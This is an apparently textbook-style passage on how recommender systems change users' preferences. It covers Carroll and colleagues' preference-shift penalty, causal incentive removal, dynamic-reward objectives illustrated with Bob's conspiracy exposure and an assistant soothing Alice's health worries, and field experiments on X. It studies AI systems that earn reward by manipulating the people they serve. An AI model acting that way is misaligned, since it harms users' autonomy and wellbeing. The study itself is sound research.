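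Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that platforms estimate how a new policy would change users before they launch it. Their model represents a user's preferences as a vector u, a list of numbers, and each item as a matching vector x. The value she gets from engaging with the item is

u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

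With two topics, guitar and outrage, Ruth's preferences might be (0.6, 0.4). A guitar lesson, (1, 0), is then worth 0.6 to her, and an outrage clip, (0, 1), is worth 0.4.

A platform can't observe u, so the method assumes a model of how preferences produce choices. This is the noisily rational model from the chapter on inference, in which people usually but not always pick the item they value most. A neural network receives records of what past users were shown and what they picked, and estimates each user's next preferences. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, put through the choice model, make the users' actual next choices as probable as possible. The network thus learns how preferences change without being given a theory of how they do.

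The platform can then simulate a policy it has never used. The policy proposes a list of items, and the estimated preferences determine which one the simulated user picks. The network adds that pick to her history and updates its estimate of her preferences, and the cycle repeats. By running many simulations, the platform can see how the policy would probably change people's preferences without exposing anyone to it.

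The platform still needs to decide which predicted changes are worrying. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They name some "safe shifts", which they are fairly willing to trust, and measure how far a policy departs from them. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they define as the way preferences would move if the recommender showed random items. The distance is

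D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t(safe)]

x_t is the item the user picks at step t under the new policy, u_t represents her preferences at that step, and u_t(safe) represents what her preferences would have been under the safe shift. E averages over the ways events might unfold, and Σ adds up the steps. A large D means she values what she is watching mainly because the policy has changed her.

Suppose a new policy leads Ruth to pick three outrage clips in a row. The numbers are invented, and nothing in the example is random.

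| Step | Preferences under new policy (guitar, outrage) | Value of clip | Preferences under random feed | Value of same clip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.9 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **1.9** | | **1.3** | **D = 0.6** |

Every clip is worth 0.4 under Ruth's initial preferences, so D measured against those preferences is 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7. An engagement metric would record only that the value of each clip more than doubled. Ruth's interest in the guitar also fell by half, but D misses this because she picked no lessons.

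To train a policy that avoids such shifts, the researchers scored the items it chose in three ways, by the user's current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with a random feed. The policy's reward was the sum of these scores, which for Ruth's three clips would be 1.9 + 1.2 + 1.3 = 4.4. The researchers used the same sum to compare policies over ten-step sessions with simulated users.

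| Policy | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning policy, which maximised long-run engagement, scored 35% worse than the myopic policy, and the myopic policy scored 40% worse than the penalised one. D, measured against the random feed, was 8.58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 0.71 for the penalised one. But the penalised policy produced about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, so a company that looked only at engagement would have launched the most manipulative of the three policies.

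These percentages are weak evidence about real platforms. The researchers trained the penalised policy on the same sum they used to judge it, which gave it an advantage. They also designed the simulation so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards certain tastes, which made their choices less random. The simulated users followed an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that suit what they expect to be offered, but real people may not behave this way.

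The method also depends on a choice model that no platform knows for certain, although the estimates held up fairly well when the researchers deliberately used a somewhat wrong one. Errors in the network matter too. When the researchers trained the policies entirely on the network's simulations, the network still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but it scored the unpenalised policy at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, so it would have understated the danger.

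The random feed is a debatable standard for judging which preference changes are natural. Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how preferences would develop in someone who could consider all the available content, but used randomly chosen items as a practical substitute. Random selection removes the algorithm's influence but not the influence of what people upload. If half the videos on a platform were outrage clips, a growing taste for outrage could count as natural.

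### Removing the incentive

Other remedies change what the system is rewarded for, which avoids having to judge preference shifts. Myopic training is the simplest, but selection among rankers can defeat it, and it does not address side effects. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic policy pushed users in the same direction as the reinforcement-learning policy, but less strongly.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* how to spot this problem on a causal diagram. If a path of arrows runs from the system's decision through the user's opinions to the system's reward, the system may be able to get more reward by changing those opinions. They call this an instrumental control incentive. A recommender rewarded for clicks has such a path, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks.

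They suggest removing the path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's *original* preferences. The system would then get no reward for cultivating a taste for outrage in Ruth, since the model would still score clips by her old tastes. For this to work, the model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts. One way to ensure this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

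The drawback is that the model of the user goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed but keeps getting recommendations based on her old interests. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also warns that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if the system can control another in its place. A system with no incentive to change Ruth's opinions might still have an incentive to change her mood, which could in turn change her opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that, on one plausible interpretation, a recommender that optimises against a model of the user still adapts its behaviour to how its recommendations influence her.

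Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm it on purpose, and they give people's preferences as an example. Their method scores each action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

They illustrate it with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. A path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person's position were beyond its control, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it will use the short path. A recommender built this way could respond when Ruth's tastes changed for other reasons,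 but would gain nothing by changing them itself.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger's team had built. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, and it did not make recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

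Some designs target users' habits rather than their tastes. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) combined a module that optimizes for engagement with one that is rewarded when users disengage and penalized when they stay too long. This reduced addiction-like behaviour in simulated users. In a simpler version, many of them eventually left the platform.

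### When the change is welcome

Suppose a different policy had offered Ruth guitar lessons, and her enthusiasm for them had grown from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 1.1. Under the random feed in the table, the same lessons would have been worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 to her. D is then 2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6, the same as for the outrage clips, so D can't distinguish a change Ruth hoped for from one she would regret.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) objects to both penalties and causal remedies on the grounds that some people like how a recommender is changing them, and causal analysis can't identify those people. One author dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A system that held him to his original tastes would prevent a change he wants.

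The objection is strongest against penalties, which discourage every shift that nobody has listed as safe. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless policies, and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. Removing the incentive to change preferences is milder because, as Krueger and colleagues note, a system without that incentive need not have an incentive to preserve them. A user can still change her mind after hearing a good argument, but the system has no incentive to help her do so. Ashton and Franklin's own solution is to learn users' meta-preferences, which a later chapter discusses.

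### How far real users have shifted

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative or unwanted preference change recommenders cause in practice. Larger experiments have since appeared, but most measure political attitudes and behaviour, which are only part of a person's preferences.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the closest real counterpart to the random baseline, an experiment run with a short-video platform in India. The platform replaced the personalised feed of two million randomly chosen users with random posts, while six million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, users with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, which in this study meant abusive political posts aimed at India's Muslim minority.

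The tastes of users with the random feed seem to have changed much less than their feeds. When they saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than users with the personalised feed. Kalra takes this as a sign that people seek out what they already like. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a difference as small as five percentage points. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%.

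But these people had been using a personalised feed before the experiment. The study shows that a month without personalisation did not undo their preferences, but it does not show whether the feed had helped form them.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. People who switched the other way did not change significantly.

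The researchers attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and 11.7% of users who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so it continued to influence them through the accounts they had chosen. This may also help explain why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes, since they switched the algorithm off and could have missed a change that had already happened.

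The X result is modest and has limits. It rests on the roughly 1,200 participants who started on the chronological feed, which they had chosen even though most users left that setting alone. Neither switch affected party identification or hostility towards the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to shift. However, Gauthier and colleagues mention another independent experiment on X that changed how people felt about the opposing party by moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed.

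Slow changes are the hardest to measure. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on live platforms capture real behaviour but usually cover short periods, while simulations can cover longer ones only by assuming how people change. The field experiments also don't show why a feed had its effect. X's algorithm could have shifted opinions as a side effect of showing people what they would react to, or because its training rewarded the shift. To distinguish these explanations under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a researcher would have to retrain the system in a world where recommendations don't change people, which is possible only in simulation.

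## Which preferences to serve when preferences change

When a recommender changes what people like, its designers must decide whether it should serve the preferences a person had at the start, the ones they have now, or the ones they will have later. Collecting more data can't settle this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible answers and finds that each one either gives the system an incentive to influence people in ways they might not want or makes it too cautious to be very useful.

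One example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should obey, and the question is even harder if the assistant can influence what she wants. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that would satisfy her more than encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but with habits that would once have horrified her.

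### A decision process with changing rewards

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the action affects what state the world will be in next, and a single fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a whole family of them, one for each frame of mind the person could come to have. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

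- S, the possible states of the world, such as what a user has already seen.
- Θ (capital theta), the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she judges events, such as her tastes, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the system, such as showing a particular video.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
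- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that action and its result.

The transition function T lets an action change the person as well as the world. The reward function R has a subscript for the person's cognitive state, so she can judge from one state events that would happen while she was in another. For example, someone who hands over her car keys before a party is judging, while sober, what she might do when drunk.

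A policy is best by the lights of θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all the steps, including those at which the person is no longer in θ. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the lights of every cognitive state she could reach. In symbols, there is no policy π that maximises

E[Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)]

for all θ in Θ at once. When such a policy does exist, it is the natural one to use. Otherwise the designer has to decide whose scores count, which is a value judgement. She can't avoid it by treating θ as one more fact about the world and writing a single large reward function, because she would still have to decide which cognitive state scores each step.

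### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state by the next step. He scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System exposes him |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
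| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Never showing the user conspiracy content is the best policy according to his natural preferences, even if he has somehow become a conspiracy theorist. But his influenced preferences favor always showing it, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

One option is to let Bob score each step by the preferences he has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time objective. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximises roughly this, since each click reflects the user's frame of mind at the time. Under this objective, Bob's first exposure scores −100, because he is still in his natural state, and each later one scores +100.

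| Steps | Never expose Bob | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the system earns more by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

A defender of the real-time objective might accept this result. If +100 correctly measures how much the later Bob values the content, perhaps the system should show it to him. This assumes that scores from different times can be added up and that the two Bobs use the same scale. If the natural Bob tried to protect himself by making his objection larger the longer the system planned ahead, the influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the two would never settle on a pair of numbers.

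The scale matters even when a person's possible selves agree on which action is better. In another of the paper's examples, someone scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in her original state, and 25 and 20 in the influenced state, so she prefers inaction in both. Yet over ten steps, inaction earns a real-time total of 50, while influencing her at every step but the last earns 185, because all her scores are higher in the influenced state.

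### Serving the original preferences

An alternative is to use Bob's initial preferences as the fixed standard. If the system learns his preferences while he is in his natural state, it will not expose him to conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep exposing him. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, the system would expose him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob for his preferences again may not help, because if the system has kept him in the influenced state, he will ask to stay there.

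A system that keeps serving a person's original preferences can also cause the person to lose them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and score each further step −10. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, even though becoming a poet made him lose that ambition.

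A system that ignores later preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Derek's case shows. He can get what he wants now only by becoming someone who doesn't want it. The system would act the same way however miserable the poet would be.

### Eight objectives

In the table below, r_t(θ) is the score a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in θ_t at step t and ends in θ_H. All totals are expected values.

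| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r_t(θ_t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It pays to move people into states with high scores |
| Final | Σ r_t(θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections to influence count for nothing |
| Initial | Σ r_t(θ₀) | A system that ignores new preferences should have no reason to create them | Lock-in, or a push away from θ₀ |
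| Natural-shift | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) · r_t(θ) | People change even without the system, and it should keep up | No help in improving on that course, and some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies under which preferences develop as they would under inaction | Influence becomes impossible | There may be little left for the system to do |
| Myopic | r_t(θ_t), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Immediate influence remains, and the system is less capable |
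| Privileged | Σ r_t(θ\*), for one chosen θ\* | Some preferences are the right ones to serve | Somebody must choose θ\*, and serving it can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A Pareto-efficient choice among policies that every θ rates at least as highly as inaction | The system should leave no version of the person worse off | Often only inaction qualifies |

The natural-shift objective is related to the "safe shifts" of the previous chapter. The privileged objective covers several older proposals, such as correcting for a person's cognitive biases or asking what she would want if she knew more and thought faster. Nobody can enter that ideal state of mind, so a designer has to guess what a person in it would say.

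ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every θ

Pareto efficiency then rules out a policy if another policy scores higher by one θ and no lower by any other. Unlike the constrained objective, ParetoUD permits influence. The paper's example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but all the possible Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore push Taylor towards either career, though ParetoUD gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

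The next table shows what seven of the objectives recommend for Bob, for Derek, and for a reader who enjoys clickbait briefly and then becomes disillusioned. It omits the privileged objective because that objective's recommendation depends on the choice of θ\*.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Expose him | Leave him alone | Ordinary ones, then clickbait at the last step |
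| Final | Expose him | Encourage poetry until the last step, then stop | Ordinary ones |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Ordinary ones |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Ordinary ones |

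Bob starts in his natural state here. A system optimizing the final objective would expose him even if it had only one step, because he would approve of the exposure afterwards. Its stranger plan for Derek is to stop at the last step, so that his ambition returns in time for him to look back on the poetry with approval.

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid a bad result in all three cases, and in two of them they do so by having the system do nothing. In the third, the researchers had defined showing ordinary headlines as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Defining inaction is a serious difficulty for feeds, which have to show something. Researchers have used a chronological feed, a random feed, another recommender and no platform at all as the neutral baseline. A change that leaves everyone better off than under one of these baselines may leave someone worse off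 than under another.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her, or leave her alone, which would keep her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants to be nudged even at times when she will be too tired to want it.

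These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people who would object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana off the couch, at least some of the time. But any objective that depends only on the scores and on how the person changes must treat the two cases alike, so if it rules out converting Bob, it also rules out nudging Diana.

One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and that a fuller model would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but doubt that designers could get people to express everything relevant as scores. A designer who only had to consider Diana could favour the energised Diana. But a social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, so its designer needs one objective that works for cases like Bob's as well as Diana's.

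### Why changing the planning horizon is not enough

Bob was safe as long as the system planned no more than two steps ahead, which suggests keeping the planning horizon short. Some researchers had recommended short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others had pointed out that systems with a horizon of one step can still manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues explain this disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

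A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system can't learn a ten-step strategy for changing somebody if its training covers only five steps. It also gives influence more time to increase total reward, as it did with Bob. The paper proves a general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and no way for the person to change back. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best long-run average without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't cover him, but the reasoning is similar because 100 per step eventually adds up to more than 10 per step, however much reward is lost on the first step.

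The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can account for the later harm its influence does. In the example of the headline reader, with invented numbers, a clickbait headline is worth 3 to her and an ordinary one 2 while she trusts the feed. After one piece of clickbait, she permanently loses that trust, and an ordinary headline is worth only 1. A system with a one-step horizon picks clickbait. Over ten steps, clickbait followed by nine ordinary headlines gives a total of 12, while ten ordinary headlines give 20. Saving the clickbait for the last step gives 21. If the system instead makes a new plan before each headline, always looking at least two steps ahead, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never uses it.

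YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to reveal the downside of clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to form addictive habits in users, so no single horizon is safe against both. In one case constructed by Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onwards.

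It can also be hard to tell what a recommender's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube picked videos one at a time, but it did so by predicted watch time for the whole session, which includes the effects of whatever the recommender will show later. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version of the system, the choices improve a little by that long-term measure. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that filtering and re-ranking may weaken the effect.

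### What philosophers advise a changing self

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people who choose for themselves. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit discussed two theories of rational choice that have different implications for Derek. On the present-aim theory, he should act on the aims he has now, without giving special weight to those he will have later, so he should become a poet. A system that followed this theory would behave much like one with the initial objective, perhaps updated as his aims changed. On the self-interest theory, he should do what is best for him in the long run, even if it conflicts with his present desires. That probably counts against poetry, but it leaves open what "best" means for someone whose standards will change. Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because every judgement is made at a particular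 time.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that there is no rational basis for deciding whether to have an experience that can substantially change one's values. Paul would presumably tell Derek and the designer of his assistant that no calculation from his present or future preferences can settle the matter.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is more hopeful. He was deciding whether to adopt a child, when his current values might favour remaining child-free and his values as a parent might favour parenthood. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he came to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The person choosing weights and combines the values of past, present and future selves.

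In Bob's case, the better action depends on the weights. Suppose that at every step a system gives weight w to his natural preferences and 1 − w to his influenced ones. Each exposure is worth 100 − 200w, and each step of inaction is worth 110w − 100. Inaction is better only if w is above about 0.65, so a system that weighted both sets of preferences equally would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's framework as significant progress, but find it unclear how anyone would choose the weights over many decisions. If Bob revised them every time, he might never follow a consistent plan. Pettigrew is also concerned with people making their own decisions, whereas a recommender may have created one of the selves whose values it is weighing.

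Pettigrew takes up that problem in work on nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. One common test is whether people judge themselves better off after the nudge. Pettigrew discusses a concern, raised by Paul and Cass Sunstein, that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. The influenced Bob, for example, would pass this test. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, Pettigrew instead proposes that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Unambiguous desirability extends this condition to whole sequences of actions and to every state the person could reach.

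*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* applies Paul's and Pettigrew's ideas to AI assistants. It argues that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences through which they would grow. It suggests rapidly updating the assistant's model of the user, which may partly prevent lock-in. This would help someone whose values changed for her own reasons, but it wouldn't help Bob, because a system that quickly learned his new preferences would be even more likely to keep serving them.

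### Telling a new preference from a bad day

Carroll and colleagues assume the system knows every cognitive state and how the person moves between them. A real system would first have to work out whether the person has changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each of the 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 choices within two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so people wouldn't recognise them.

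When people faced the same choice more than once, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice, and more often for harder choices. Models trained on people's answers also had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher when predicting the least consistent people than when predicting the most consistent, depending on the type of model.

Some people relied on fewer features of the patients over the sessions. They might have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or working out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. Allocating kidneys is very different from choosing videos, and two weeks is a short time. But nobody was trying to influence these people, so a recommender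 that treated every changed answer as a new preference, or as evidence of its own influence, would often be wrong.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

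- Inner coherence: it should not set her short-term wants too far against her goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not strongly regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity: her factual errors on matters that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
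- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence limits the distance, at each step, between a user's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline. No single distance may exceed a maximum, and the sum of the distances may not exceed a budget. In the previous chapter's example, three outrage clips moved Ruth's preferences for guitar and outrage to (0.3, 0.9), while a random feed would have left them at (0.7, 0.4). Adding the absolute differences at each step gives distances of 0, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 1.1. Unlike the earlier measure, this one counts her lost interest in the guitar. But it also counts changes she would welcome, such as her growing enthusiasm for guitar lessons in the same chapter, which would use 0.6 of the budget if her other preferences stayed the same.

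The limits work better together than separately. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, since the influenced Bob would look back without regret. Epistemic integrity should still protect him, because conspiracy theories would give him false beliefs. Bounded influence might also protect him. Diana's workouts involve no false beliefs, so the combined limits could allow her change while blocking Bob's, provided the influence budget was large enough.

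Kanwal and Tran have not tested the scheme, and they leave open how to measure preferences, how strict each limit should be and which baseline to use. They acknowledge that the five limits are normative choices and not the only correct ones. A baseline of no intervention, for example, would be a poor standard for someone already on a path of addiction.

Carroll and colleagues also expect designers to keep making such judgements. A system that helps only where every version of the person would agree may do very little, but otherwise somebody must decide which influence is acceptable, and may be wrong. They are still "cautiously optimistic", and suggest that AI systems might reach acceptable trade-offs, as people and societies already do. People often help friends whose wishes change, in ways that everyone considers acceptable, without a general theory of whose wishes should count, and societies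 hold elections although every method of combining votes has flaws. However, a friend can ask which changes a person would welcome. In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob has no direct way to answer that question, because he can score what the system does but not the change from one set of preferences to another.

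## User-directed preference change

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should learn its users' meta-preferences. Bob could then say whether he wants to become someone who likes conspiracy theories, and in his natural state he would presumably say no. Diana, whose scores for a workout matched his exactly, might say that she has wanted for years to enjoy exercise.

User-directed preference change is a shift in preferences that the user chooses as a goal and the recommender helps bring about. In its strongest form, the idea allows a recommender to influence a user's preferences only if she wants the change and accepts how it comes about. If both conditions hold, a designer doesn't have to keep the user's tastes fixed, penalise every departure from a random feed, or decide for her whether guitar lessons are better than outrage clips.

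### Wanting to want

The idea starts from Frankfurt's concept of second-order desires. His standard example is an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. When the addict acts on the craving, Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". Brown uses this to define one part of authenticity, which he calls volitional alignment, as acting on desires that one endorses. On his account, the desires Ruth endorses better reflect who she really is, even on evenings when she watches clips until midnight.

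People do act on such desires. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using the limits into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. But someone who sets a limit may want to do less of something without wishing she liked it less.

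Ashton and Franklin sort a person's likes and dislikes by whether she approves of having them. The examples below are Ruth's.

| | She likes it | She dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| **She approves of her attitude** | Righteous pleasure: playing a song she has learned | Righteous hatred: videos of cruelty to animals |
| **She disapproves of her attitude** | Guilty pleasure: outrage clips | Guilty hatred: practising scales |

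Behaviour alone doesn't show which of the two pleasures led to a click, or which of the two hatreds led to a skipped video. A recommender that learned only from behaviour would stop offering Ruth exercises on scales, just as it would stop offering videos of cruelty.

A recommender system should not treat every guilty pleasure as a request for help. Ruth may be slightly embarrassed by a dating show but have no wish to stop enjoying it. Ashton and Franklin therefore distinguish approval of a current preference from a conative preference, which is about the preferences one will have in future. A system can wrong someone by changing her against her conative preferences, or by preventing a change she wants, as Carroll and colleagues' penalties might.

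Meta-preferences may also be a steadier target than ordinary preferences. Ashton and Franklin point out that passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat but won't change her wish to be healthy, though a larger event such as chronic illness can.

### Accepting the method

Ruth might want to lose her taste for outrage clips and still object to a feed that made her ashamed each time she watched one. Ashton and Franklin call this a preference-change preference, a preference about what causes one's preferences to change. Most people like changing through knowledge and experience they sought out themselves. They dislike manipulation, which Ashton and Franklin describe as an outside party deliberately changing a person without permission in a way that reduces the person's autonomy.

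Ashton and Franklin reject the view, held by some philosophers, that manipulation has to be hidden, because a person can know exactly how a technique works and still be manipulated by it. If they are right, a platform can't make its influence acceptable just by disclosing it. Secrecy still makes manipulation worse. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal influence undermines autonomy because the person can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. They also warn about "sludge", which includes making a task needlessly slow or complicated. A platform that let Ruth set goals but buried the option five menus deep would be using sludge.

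In the most demanding proposal, Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about violence or sex before they watch. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a film rating describes the film and not its effect on the viewer. A single video also rarely changes anybody. If Ruth's taste for outrage grew over four hundred clips, each request for consent would have concerned something trivial, and she would soon have stopped reading them. It makes more sense for her to consent to a direction of change over a set period.

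A simpler proposal is for the system to show the user the preferences it has inferred. Suppose these include a taste for 1970s musicals. If she says this doesn't fit her, the system can treat the times she watched them as an anomaly instead of a new preference.

### Moving simulated users towards their goals

*What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis at Radboud University, tested user-directed preference change in a simulation. It used content-based recommenders, which predict a user's preferences from the features of items and recommend items that match. The thesis added a way for users to give corrective feedback about how they wanted their preferences to change. The recommenders included these meta-preferences in their predictions, so they ranked items partly by what users wanted to like.

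The simulation ran on *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for studying the effects of recommenders on society. The tool represents a user's tastes as a vector. After the user chooses an item, it can rotate her vector part of the way towards the item's vector, so that she comes to like such items more.

A two-topic example shows how a goal can work under this drift rule. The numbers and the formula for combining the goal with the prediction are invented. Ruth's arrow has length 1. It points to 0° if she cares only about the guitar and to 90° if she cares only about outrage. She starts at 60°, so her interest in the guitar is cos 60° = 0.50 and her interest in outrage is sin 60° = 0.87. She watches whatever comes first, and each item turns her arrow a tenth of the remaining way towards it.

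An ordinary ranker shows her a clip, since 0.87 is more than 0.50. Now suppose she sets the goal (1, 0), all guitar, and the system ranks items by

(1 − w) × predicted preferences + w × goal

With w = 0.5 this gives (0.75, 0.43), and a lesson comes first.

| Items watched | Ordinary ranker: guitar | Ordinary ranker: outrage | With goal: guitar | With goal: outrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
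| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
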